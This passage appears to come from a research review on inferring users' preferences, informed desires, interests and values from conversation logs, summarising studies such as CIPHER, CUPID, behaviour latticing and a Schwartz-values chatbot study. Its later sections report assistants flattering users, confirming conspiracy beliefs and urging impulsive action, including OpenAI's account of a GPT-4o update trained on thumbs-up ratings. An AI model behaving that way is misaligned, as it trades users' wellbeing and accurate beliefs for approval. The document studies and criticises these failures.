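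Splitting the data by context can produce misleading gaps by chance. If context made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear only about once in 180 tries. But a system could also split her choices by time of day, programming language, project and so on. If it tried 40 unrelated splits of this size, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one showed a gap like this by luck. The system therefore needs some reason to think a context matters, or new choices to test it on. The log also has to record the context, and a user who types "write a function that parses dates" may not mention who else will read the code.

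### Turning edits into written preferences

An edit tells a system more than a choice between two answers, because it shows what the user would rather have had. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a framework called PRELUDE, in which an agent infers a written description of the user's preference from her past edits. Their method for doing this, CIPHER, works as follows when a user asks for, say, a summary of an article:

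1. CIPHER turns the article into a list of numbers that represents its content, and uses this to find the most similar articles from the past.
2. It retrieves the preference stored with each of them, such as "bullet points" or "brief and factual". If there are several, a language model combines them into one description.
3. The agent writes the summary with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the summary. CIPHER counts how many tokens (words or parts of words) it would take to turn the agent's version into hers.
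5. If she changed very little, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise it asks the language model what preference would best explain her edits, and stores the answer with the new article.

Without the rule about small edits, a language model asked to explain an almost unchanged draft would conclude that the user has no preference. But the draft may have needed few changes because it already met her preference.

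CIPHER doesn't retrain the language model, so it can serve many users without much computation, and each user could read and correct her stored descriptions. For the developer above, it might store "terse" with her private scripts and "descriptive names and comments" with her shared code. This would work only if CIPHER could tell the two kinds of code apart. A private script and a shared module that both parse invoices might seem almost identical.

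Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 playing the user. They gave the user a different preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. They didn't tell the agent the document type. The table shows the total tokens edited over 200 documents, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
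| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, combining five past preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Agent given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, an agent that learned a single preference did worse than one that learned none. The researchers suggest that the single preference pushed the agent firmly towards one style, so its summaries needed heavy editing wherever that style was wrong. CIPHER did much better, but the user still had to make about five times as many edits as when the agent knew the true preference.

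The simulated user edited only to satisfy its assigned preference, whereas real users also fix factual errors and cut sentences to fit a length limit. CIPHER would try to infer a preference from those edits too. Three people also edited some of the summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers gave them, so the experiment didn't test whether CIPHER could learn a person's own preferences.

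### Knowing which preference applies

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer a preference that depends on context. In one example, a researcher wants her paper to focus on classical methods when she is writing with Dr. Chen, with whom she has had disagreements, and to embrace computational methods when she is writing with Dr. Park, who favours them.

CUPID has 756 of these cases, each with eight earlier sessions and a new request. In each session, a language model playing the user mentioned the context, then criticised the assistant's answers, hinting at the preference until an answer met that preference. The model being tested read the sessions and had to state the preference behind the new request.

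Another model scored the result by breaking the true and inferred preferences into parts and comparing them. Precision is the share of the inferred parts that were right, and recall is the share of the true parts that the model found. For example, if the true preference has three parts and a model lists four, two of them correct, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. The best model's precision and recall were close to these figures.

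| Model | Precision, all sessions | Recall, all sessions | Precision, relevant sessions only | Recall, relevant sessions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant sessions. The models did much better when they saw only the sessions that shared the new request's context and preference. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% drew on the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, more often ignored the history and guessed from the request alone. When told the true preference, seven of the ten models wrote answers that scored above 9 out of 10 for satisfying it.

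Most models did best when the user had reversed an earlier preference, which the researchers had expected to be hard. The relevant sessions tended to come last, and the models relied most on recent sessions. Relying on recent sessions helps when a preference has changed, but it would mislead an agent if a developer had spent the past week on private scripts and then asked for shared code.

The models tested in CUPID are now old. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on a related problem. They gave each model the user's preference, so it didn't have to infer it, and asked it to respond to the same request in two situations, only one of which called for applying the preference. When choosing from four replies, the models got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs, depending on the model. When writing their own replies,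 they did so in only 4% to 18%. The models usually applied the preference in both situations.

Some of these failures are debatable. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another coffee shop later. Lu and colleagues counted this as a failure because the user's limited credit was supposed to override the preference, but a real coffee enthusiast might have agreed with Claude.

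Preferences can also change without the user saying so. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) simulated 360 users over six months. One user preferred Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, after which she wanted direct frameworks. She mentioned her new job but didn't restate her preference. Models had to choose from five answers, one of which often matched the user's old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

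The low scores are partly by design, since the researchers kept only the questions that five models had got wrong without the full history. Sticking with the old preference can also be sensible. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, asking them before and after a planned event to rate preferences it might affect. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in several of those preferences. If an assistant knows only that a user has a new job, its best guess is probably that most of her preferences are unchanged. But some of the simulated users later expressed their new preference, and an assistant should have noticed that.

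### Training on everyone's logs

Developers can also use logs to improve a model for all its users. To do this, they need to know whether a complaint is about a fault in the answer or only reflects one person's taste.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each answer that had drawn negative feedback, one using only the original request and the other also using the old answer and the feedback. On conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model favoured the version informed by feedback 48% of the time when it was given the feedback, but only 19% when it wasn't. This isn't surprising, because users' feedback often included requests they hadn't made originally.

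They then trained small models on each set of answers. The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using conversations from WildChat. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different scales.

| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (longer, harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Answers written without the feedback | 6.38 | 28.0 |
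| Answers written with the feedback | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Training on praise is also a problem because some users praise a model for complying with harmful requests.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies more with the judges than with the feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example changing a command to delete inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. A small model fixed 77.9% of the planted errors when it was told how, and 42.7% when it was only asked to improve the answer. A larger model fixed 95.6% when told how and 86.3% when only asked to improve the answer. Saying only that something was wrong also helped both models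 a little.

When the larger model needed feedback to fix the error, a stronger model acting as judge picked the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. The paper suggests that a judge tends to miss the same errors that a similar model can't find on its own. If so, a company that relies on such judges could discard some of its most useful feedback.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker. The larger model resolved 89% of complaints when it was given real users' feedback, and 70% when it wasn't. But a complaint counted as resolved if a language model judged that the new answer addressed it, and these judgments agreed with a human check only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.24). An answer written in response to a complaint also tends to address it, whether or not the answer is better overall.

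Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model filter the real feedback to keep only what should apply to every user who asked the same question, and it kept 47.9%. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given good evidence about herself, but other people asking for pasta may want meat. So a personal assistant should remember some of the feedback that developers should leave out when training a model for everyone.

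Wang and colleagues designed a system called UNO to learn from logs without picking up too much noise. It turns each user complaint into rules. If a user says that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, one rule might be to use plain language. The model revises its answer to follow the rules. UNO then groups similar requests and rules, and measures how far the rules in each group differ from those the model would have generated on its own.

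When the difference is small, UNO trains an add-on to the model to prefer the revised answers. When it is large, or when that training doesn't help, UNO trains a separate critic to suggest improvements to the model's first draft. This caution is needed because surprising feedback might contain information the model lacks or might just be noise, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two.

The tests of UNO mainly used simulated users. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, UNO raised the score of phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, from 46.5 to 52.6, while training phi-4 directly on the same pairs of answers lowered it to 32.6. UNO also did better than the alternatives on real conversations. But it learns from many people's logs at once, so feedback from a user with unusual tastes could look like noise. To tell them apart, a personal assistant would need to check whether the user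 keeps making the same complaint.

### Predicting a choice without knowing the preference

A system can predict what a user will do without knowing what they want, and the reverse is also possible. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested models on records of real users' decisions, including trades. Giving the models a user's history improved their predictions, but the best way to present that history depended on what they were predicting. A short summary of the user was especially helpful for inferring their final stance, but it could be too coarse for predicting their next trade.

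Conversely, suppose the developer who writes longer code for her colleagues finds comments tedious and includes them only because her team's style guide requires them. A system that recorded "likes comments in shared code" would predict her choices as accurately as one that recorded the style guide's rule. But if the team dropped the rule, the first system would keep adding comments she had never wanted.

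Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating users whose preferences they choose. Kim and colleagues did this partly to ensure that each preference could be inferred from the sessions, and they expect models to do significantly worse in realistic settings. Real users may never mention a preference, or may not have a settled one.

Researchers could check the inference with a real developer by asking her to choose between terse and longer versions of some shared code in a project with no style guide, and then asking for her reasons. If she chose the terse version and said she writes comments only because her team insists, the system would have been wrong about what she likes, even though it was right about her past choices.

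## Desires and interests behind a request

Suppose the developer asks her coding agent to round each charge on an invoice to the nearest cent and then add the charges. Three charges of $0.334 would total $0.99, but adding before rounding would give $1.00. If she hasn't noticed the difference, she would probably want the second method once someone pointed it out. That is her desire, in the sense of what she would want if informed, but nothing she has said or done so far expresses it.

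The user's behaviour is even weaker evidence of what is in her interest. Even if she had all the facts, she might prefer to leave such details to the agent, which could be bad for her if she ends up unable to check an invoice herself.

### What more information would change

To infer a desire, a system has to estimate what the user already knows. The developer may know that the totals can be off by a cent and have chosen this method because her customers' accounting software uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten developers who don't know about the difference would change the request if they learned of it, while those who do know would keep it. If there is a 70% chance that she doesn't know, there is a 63% chance that she would want something else. If there is only a 20% chance that she doesn't know, that falls to 18%. A system might therefore have reason to warn one user but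 not another who makes the same request.

Taken literally, a fully informed developer would know everything about a bug and have no use for an explanation of it. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. The fully informed developer might well want the actual developer to read the explanation.

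A log sometimes shows how learning a single fact changes what a user asks for. If she writes, "Oh, customers see that figure? Then round at the end," the system can compare her requests from before and after she learned the fact. This is probably the best evidence of a desire that a log can contain, although it covers only one fact, and no system can consult a fully informed version of the user.

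### Estimating what a user knows

In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) tested how well language models can judge people's knowledge from their messages. They used 27,188 messages that 43 people posted on one company's Slack over seven and a half years. The models listed technical terms from each person's messages and judged whether the person knew, might know or didn't know each one. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

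The seven models were off by 21 to 33 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with half of its errors at 15 points or less, and GPT-4o did worst. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The study has no simple baseline. If the participants' ratings had been spread evenly across the scale, a system that answered "50" every time would have been wrong by about 26 points. The two Gemini models would have beaten it, the two Claude models would have done slightly worse, and the three OpenAI models would have done clearly worse. The real baseline could be higher or lower, depending on how participants rated themselves.

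The prompt defined the lowest level as "insufficient evidence of knowledge". A model therefore had to give the same rating to someone who didn't know a method and someone who knew it but had never had a reason to mention it. An assistant that took silence about a method as ignorance of it would second-guess requests that the user had thought through.

The participants had each written between 3 and 10,819 messages. Errors tended to be large for those who had written very few, but beyond that Watanabe and Ishimaru found no steady improvement with more messages. They suggest this is because many messages are greetings or brief acknowledgements, and because people know many things they never discuss at work.

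Conversations with an AI assistant may be more revealing than messages to colleagues, because people ask an assistant about things they don't know. But users can ask only about gaps they have noticed, and the developer's request goes wrong because of a gap she hasn't noticed. She might also rate her understanding of invoices highly because she has never heard of the rounding problem, so a short test would be a better check than her own rating.

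### From observations to motives

A system also needs to know what the user cares about, or it can't tell which facts would change her mind. Zhao and colleagues developed behaviour latticing, a method that looks for the motives behind patterns of behaviour. It is a response to the inversion problem, the difficulty of working back from behaviour to mental states. For example, a student who has ChatGPT do her homework may also want to master the subject. An assistant that learned only from what she does would offer to do more of her homework.

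The method has four steps:

1. The system divides the user's data into sessions. A session is one conversation with a chatbot or one day of computer use, which the system records in screenshots.
2. A language model writes observations about each session. In one example, Amy asked ChatGPT to make part of her paper more theoretical, then rejected the result as "too pretentious". The prompt tells the model to infer feelings from actions such as pausing and deleting, because reading a sad article doesn't mean that someone is sad.
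3. A model groups observations that recur or conflict, and proposes a motive to explain each group. It concluded that Amy wanted AI to speed up her writing but that this clashed with her strong personal voice.
4. The model then does the same with the motives from different sessions, noting which ones recur and which belong to a particular setting. Its final statement was that Amy wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. It applied this only to presenting her academic work.

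Latticing is named for the crossing links it draws between observations and motives, since one observation can support several motives or none. These links let the method connect actions that look unrelated. When the researchers grouped one person's observations by similar wording, they got a cluster about an air show. Latticing instead linked three observations about AI: she had asked ChatGPT whether her results made sense, written about overreliance on AI in her own paper, and asked Gemini to turn her notes into prose.

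Each final statement comes with the observations behind it, so a user could check where it came from, but the method doesn't calculate how probable those observations would be under a rival explanation. For example, a student who asks Gemini to write up her notes may be relying on AI too much, or she may have a deadline that evening. The prompt also requires at least three motives from every session, including uneventful ones, and the model must keep every unique motive in the last step, so weak guesses can remain among the final statements.

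A correct motive still isn't a desire. Amy might really worry about seeming inaccessible and, on reflection, wish that she didn't.

### How users rated the results

Zhao and colleagues compared their method, Latticing, with General User Models, a system by Shaikh and colleagues that also describes people from their screen activity but stays closer to what they did. For one participant, General User Models produced the description that he used a particular website to time his work sessions. Latticing inferred that his use of productivity tools showed an intention to work, but that he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

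Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and gave 174 ratings to statements from the two systems. Another twelve people tested Dawn, an assistant that proposes actions based on the inferred motives. They rated 140 proposed actions for 35 of their own tasks. Half of the proposals came from Dawn and half from an assistant that knew only the task's context.

| What people rated | Scale | With latticing | Comparison |
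|---|---|---|---|
| The statement reveals something important about who I am | −3 to 3 | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| The statement is accurate | −3 to 3 | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| The action addresses my underlying needs | 1 to 7 | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| The action helps with the immediate task | 1 to 7 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

Latticing gave deeper statements, but they were probably a little less accurate, as one would expect from a system that takes more risks. The researchers conclude that accuracy didn't suffer, because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). However, a second test of the same ratings did find a significant difference (p = 0.04).

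Inferring a user's motives can change what an assistant proposes. When one participant was writing a report on AI and social media, the comparison assistant offered to produce an outline with sources. Dawn offered to divide the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks, because it had inferred that she switched between apps more when she felt unsure of her work. Participants gave 40% of Dawn's proposals a 6 or 7 for addressing their needs, about twice the share for the comparison assistant. They gave 14% of Dawn's proposals a 1 or 2.

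These ratings were for proposed actions, and the results of carrying them out were less impressive. The agent completed 72% of a sample of actions from both assistants, and participants rated the quality as slightly below neutral. Nearly all the participants were also students, and all of them already used language models regularly.

Some errors came from the system judging how people should live. It inferred that the time one participant spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed about the tension but didn't think it was a problem, though the statement briefly made him doubt himself: "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" The system had assumed he ought to be doing research, which nothing on his screen could have established.

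Other errors came from having only a few days of data. The system observed one participant during spring break, and she thought its statements described only who she was that week. It also inferred that another participant browsed social media and booked personal appointments because she felt under pressure at work, when these were just habits. A third participant found some statements "dramatized".

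### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. Psychologists call this the Forer effect, after Bertram Forer, who published a classroom demonstration of it in 1949. He gave 39 students identical personality profiles, taken largely from an astrology book, that included statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The students thought the profiles were individual and rated their accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

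Several of the statements from latticing could have a similar appeal. Many graduate students would recognise themselves in two of them. One was that a participant put off important professional tasks until the deadline but was thorough about less important personal decisions. The other was that a participant looked for confirmation from other people even when she already had the relevant knowledge.

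A description of someone's anxieties will nearly always seem to reveal more about who they are than the name of a website they use, whether or not the description is true. Zhao and colleagues don't report a control for this effect. General User Models doesn't serve as a control, because its statements are mostly specific facts.

The researchers could have mixed in statements written about other participants. If people rated the statements about themselves 1.30 for accuracy and those about someone else 1.10, the statements would seem accurate mostly because they apply to many people. If they rated those about someone else −1, the system would have learned something about them as individuals. The same test would work for Dawn's proposals, since small tasks and scheduled breaks might help almost any student with a report to write.

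Some evidence suggests that the statements weren't all generic. The system linked one participant's habits of checking his Instagram likes, his ranking in coding competitions and other people's salaries, and inferred that he judged himself by external measures. He knew about each habit but had never connected them. Another participant said that she and her spouse had regularly discussed the pattern in one of the statements about her before the system produced it. Those conversations are a better check on the statement than her reaction to it, but many couples discuss common problems, so the statement could still have been generic.

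### A simulated user with a hidden list

Simulation avoids the Forer effect because the researchers know what the simulated user wants. In *From Strangers to Assistants*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a virtual home in which a robot has to work out which snacks a user wants. GPT-4o plays the user. It receives random levels of traits such as thirst and a sweet tooth, uses them to choose two or four items from a list of ten, and then answers the robot's questions with hints such as "I want something sweet and crunchy."

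The robot's software, FAMER, records which items the user has confirmed, infers her traits from the hints and asks only about what is still uncertain. It reuses what it has learned when the same user returns. The robot earns points for each right item and loses half as many for each wrong one. FAMER got close to the maximum score in nearly every round, and it did noticeably worse without the part that infers desires or the part that decides what to ask.

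This task is much easier than finding out what a real person would want if informed. The list is short and the user confirms correct guesses, so the robot could often succeed by elimination. FAMER also runs on GPT-4o, so the robot and the user probably associate the same snacks with the same hints. The researchers say a rival system misread the user when she asked for something to go with tea and it chose a cupcake instead of milk, but many people would have made the same choice.

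Wang and colleagues also use "desire" for something closer to an intention, because the simulated user already knows what she wants but won't say it. To test whether the robot can infer informed desires, they could give her a false belief. For example, she might ask for milk without knowing that it had gone off, and the robot would have to realise that she would prefer juice. The researchers could then tell her about the milk and see whether she changed her request.

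### What would be good for the user

A system needs some account of what is good for people before it can infer their interests. Philosophers have three main kinds of theory about this, and each requires different evidence.

| Theory | What is good for the developer | What a log might contain | A better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Enjoying her life and not suffering | Relief or frustration in her messages | Asking how she feels at random moments over several weeks |
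| Desire theory | Getting what she wants, or would want if informed | Her stated aims, and how she reacts to new facts | Asking her again once she knows the relevant facts |
| Objective-list theory | Having things such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not she wants them | Signs of what she is learning or neglecting | Testing her skills, or finding out how she spends her time |

Suppose the agent takes over all her debugging. She enjoys her work more and her software improves, but after a year she can't find a bug without help. A hedonist would probably say the change has been good for her. On a desire theory, that depends on whether she would have accepted the loss if she had known about it. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would say she has lost something, though she may have gained more if she now spends her evenings with friends.

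A longer log wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the theories can imply different answers about whether her year went well even when every fact about it is known. The agent's designer has to choose a theory, let the user choose one, or have the agent act only where the theories imply the same answer. For example, talking someone into losing their savings would normally count against an assistant under all of them.

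Calling something a user's "interest" can hide the fact that the designer chose it. If an agent gives its users debugging exercises, its designer has assumed that the skill is worth having, and nothing in a user's log could confirm that.

### Whether approval tracks benefit

Companies can't measure how millions of users' lives are going, so they often rely on whether people liked an answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on where this goes wrong. The researchers used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

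In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that people appeared to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software development.

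The low figure for software doesn't show that coding agents are good for developers. The researchers first filtered out purely technical conversations, and on their scale, help with technical tasks counted as harmless to the user's control over her actions. They also don't treat losing a skill as harmful in itself, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. On this view, losing the ability to debug would matter only if the developer needed it to understand her situation or act on her values.

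Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely shows the user's values or what they did next. Far fewer conversations showed signs of actual harm. About 0.05% contained evidence that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 0.02% that a user had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may not return to the same conversation to say so.

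Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three harms | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or acted against their own values | Much lower |

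So people tended to approve of conversations that risked harming them, and even of some that apparently had harmed them. Their approval was lower when they had noticed the harm. The method partly explains this, because the researchers often identified those cases by looking for users who expressed regret, and someone who has just done so is unlikely to click thumbs up.

The ratings also call for caution because they cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for reassurance may give more generous ratings, and some users may be content to let an AI system decide for them. But if users had recognised these conversations as bad for them, their ratings should have been below average, and they were above average.

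Training on people's choices doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. The researchers took a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers and tested it on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful ones. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share that were harmful. A company that wants its models to protect users' control over their own lives would therefore have to train for that explicitly.

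In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that relied too much on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

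Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process, so it went with the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

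This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, with no figures for how many people the update harmed, and the update combined several changes. It is still strong evidence that users can like a model in a trial when it isn't good for them. OpenAI also found cases in which the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. This matters for assistants that keep a user model, because they could use it to tell users what they hope to hear.

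Complaints seem to be better evidence than praise. OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, and the users in the Claude study gave low ratings when they regretted what they had done. Asking users a month later whether the advice had helped would be more informative than a thumbs up, although someone who still believed something false would probably say yes.

### The charge of paternalism

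If approval is a poor guide to people's interests, a system might try to judge those interests itself. One objection is that this is paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI system which substitutes its judgement for the user's may disempower the user even if it is meant to help. The participant who cooked with his friends experienced a mild form of this. An assistant acting on the same judgement could have started blocking out his evenings for research.

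Serving only the literal request also has drawbacks. Some of the Claude users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send, and Claude supplied them. Some of these users later wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. If the developer who asks for the wrong kind of rounding got exactly what she requested, some of her invoices would be off by a cent.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) has an example that helps separate these cases. A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could pull him back without infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

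Mill's argument supports acting on informed desires more than acting on interests. Telling the developer about the missing cent serves an aim she almost certainly has, and she can still insist on her method. Leaving a bug unfixed so that she gets some practice imposes an aim she may not share. The warning also requires much less confidence, because it takes her only a few seconds to read. If debugging took her 30 minutes and the practice might save her 40 minutes later, the agent would need to be 75% sure that she would benefit for the exercise to be worthwhile on average. A log is unlikely to justify that much confidence, and she might reasonably object even if it did.

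Dawn's results suggest that the choice is often less stark than this. Its proposals addressed people's underlying needs better and were just as useful for the task at hand, on average. People could also turn the proposals down. Zhao and colleagues suggest also letting users edit the proposed actions, or start with their own idea for the system to refine.

Offers don't help everyone, though. Carla, who values explanations but keeps choosing short answers, would probably turn down an offered explanation too. If she has said she ought to learn how her program works, the agent could ask her on a quiet day whether she would like explanations by default. She would then decide for herself, at a time when she is more likely to choose well, and the agent wouldn't have to overrule her when she is busy.

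An emergency can justify stepping in sooner. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as from abuse or suicidal thoughts. Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant should put such a person's immediate safety ahead of helping them clarify their values. The theories of well-being largely agree on these cases, and the user's own words often provide the evidence.

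## Personal and moral values inferred from conversation

A developer who works on a bug until midnight may care a lot about success, but we can't tell from this whether she thinks hiding the bug from her colleagues is acceptable. In Gabriel's terms, her ambition is a personal value and her view about hiding bugs is a moral one, so a system could infer either correctly and still be wrong about the other.

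Personal values are easier to check, because psychologists have a standard questionnaire for measuring them.

### Schwartz's theory and questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten personal values that people hold across situations: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (caring for people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, tend to go together and values far apart, such as self-direction and security, tend to conflict. A later version of his theory has 19 narrower values.

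The questionnaire for that version contains 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. One is "It is important to her to be wealthy." People rate how well each description fits them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so researchers subtract a person's average rating from her score for each value. Suppose two people both score 3.7 for tradition. The first averages 4.5 across the questionnaire, so her adjusted score is −0.8 and tradition matters less to her than most other values. The second averages 3.0, so her adjusted score is 0.7 and tradition is one of her priorities.

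Some of the descriptions sound moral, such as one about treating everyone justly, but the scores don't show how a person would answer a particular moral question. Two developers could have identical value profiles, including a 6 for that description, and still disagree about what justice requires. One may think the team should delay a release until every customer's invoices are right, while the other may think it unfair to make all the customers wait because of a bug that affects a few.

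### A month of casual chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that posed as a friend. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to learn about the user, with no mention of values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and spent 3.3 hours chatting.

The participants also filled in the 57-item questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each person's chats and answered every item as if it were that person, giving a rating, a confidence level and its reasons.

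The model gave the same rating as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. At the level of the 19 values, the model's scores correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues describe as moderate.

Picking a number from 1 to 6 at random would match a participant's rating 16.7% of the time. It would come within one point 44.4% of the time if people used all six ratings equally often. The model clearly did better than this, but the baseline is rough because people don't use the ratings equally often. Suppose they gave 25% of the items a 4, 25% a 5 and 20% a 6. A system that always answered "5" would be exactly right 25% of the time and within one point 70% of the time, without reading any chats.

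The correlation has a similar problem. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that people in most countries rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so a system that gave everyone this typical profile would also get a positive correlation. Comparing the model with a guess based on the other participants' average answers would be more informative, but Yun and colleagues don't report this comparison.

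They do report a weighted kappa for each value, which accounts for how often the model and the participants used each rating and gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. The table shows seven of the 19 values.

| Value | What the items ask about | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | Being modest and content with what one has | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | Ambition, success and recognition | 79.4% | 0.41 |
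| Tradition | Keeping family, cultural or religious customs | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power over resources | Being wealthy and showing it | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | Living in a stable, well-defended country | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | Avoiding shame and protecting one's image | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Independent thought | Forming one's own opinions | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For independent thought, the model usually came within one point but did no better than chance at telling participants apart. This is probably because most participants rated it highly and the model guessed high for most of them. The kappas for all 19 values average about 0.25, so the chats did reveal something about individuals, but less than one might assume from the 63.6%.

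The model's answers about the same value were also roughly as consistent with each other as the participants' were. This consistency isn't evidence of accuracy. On following rules, for example, the model was exactly as consistent as the participants, but the kappa was only 0.12.

### How the participants judged their profiles

Each participant then saw two unlabelled charts, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) thought their own answers gave the better picture. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

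Some of the five people who preferred the model's chart doubted their own questionnaire answers. One realised that she had misread some questions. Another, who is Korean, thought that Koreans tended to choose the middle of a scale. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the questionnaire answers.

Participants also rated answers that another Gemini model wrote on their behalf. The model answered five questions, including one about whether the wealthy have a responsibility to society and three that the participant would use to vet a new friend. The table converts the average ratings to a scale from 0% (not like me at all) to 100% (very much like me).

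| What the model's answers were based on | Likeness |
|---|---|
| The participant's chat history | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire values | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35% |

The small lead for chat history doesn't show that the chats revealed more about people's values than the questionnaire did. Participants rated style as well as opinions, and only the version based on chat history drew on how they wrote. It could also mention facts about them, and one participant said that a reference to national parks and her fear of heights made an answer feel personal. On the question about wealth, where such details probably mattered less, the questionnaire version was slightly ahead.

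### Reading silence as indifference

One participant gave a 5 to the item about wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave it a 2, explaining that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats, and the model wrongly inferred from this that he didn't care about it.

A user's silence about a subject is strong evidence of indifference only if someone who cared would probably have mentioned it. As an invented example, suppose half of all users care about national security, and 5% of those who care would mention it during a month of casual chat, compared with 1% of the rest. Silence would then lower the probability that a user cares from 50% to 49%. Now suppose half of users put family first, and 90% of them would mention a relative, compared with 40% of the rest. Silence would then lower the probability that a user puts family first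 from 50% to 14%. A system therefore needs to estimate how likely a subject was to come up before it treats silence as evidence.

The prompt that Yun and colleagues published made this error more likely because it asked for a rating from 1 to 6, with no option for "no evidence". The model could report low confidence but still had to choose a number.

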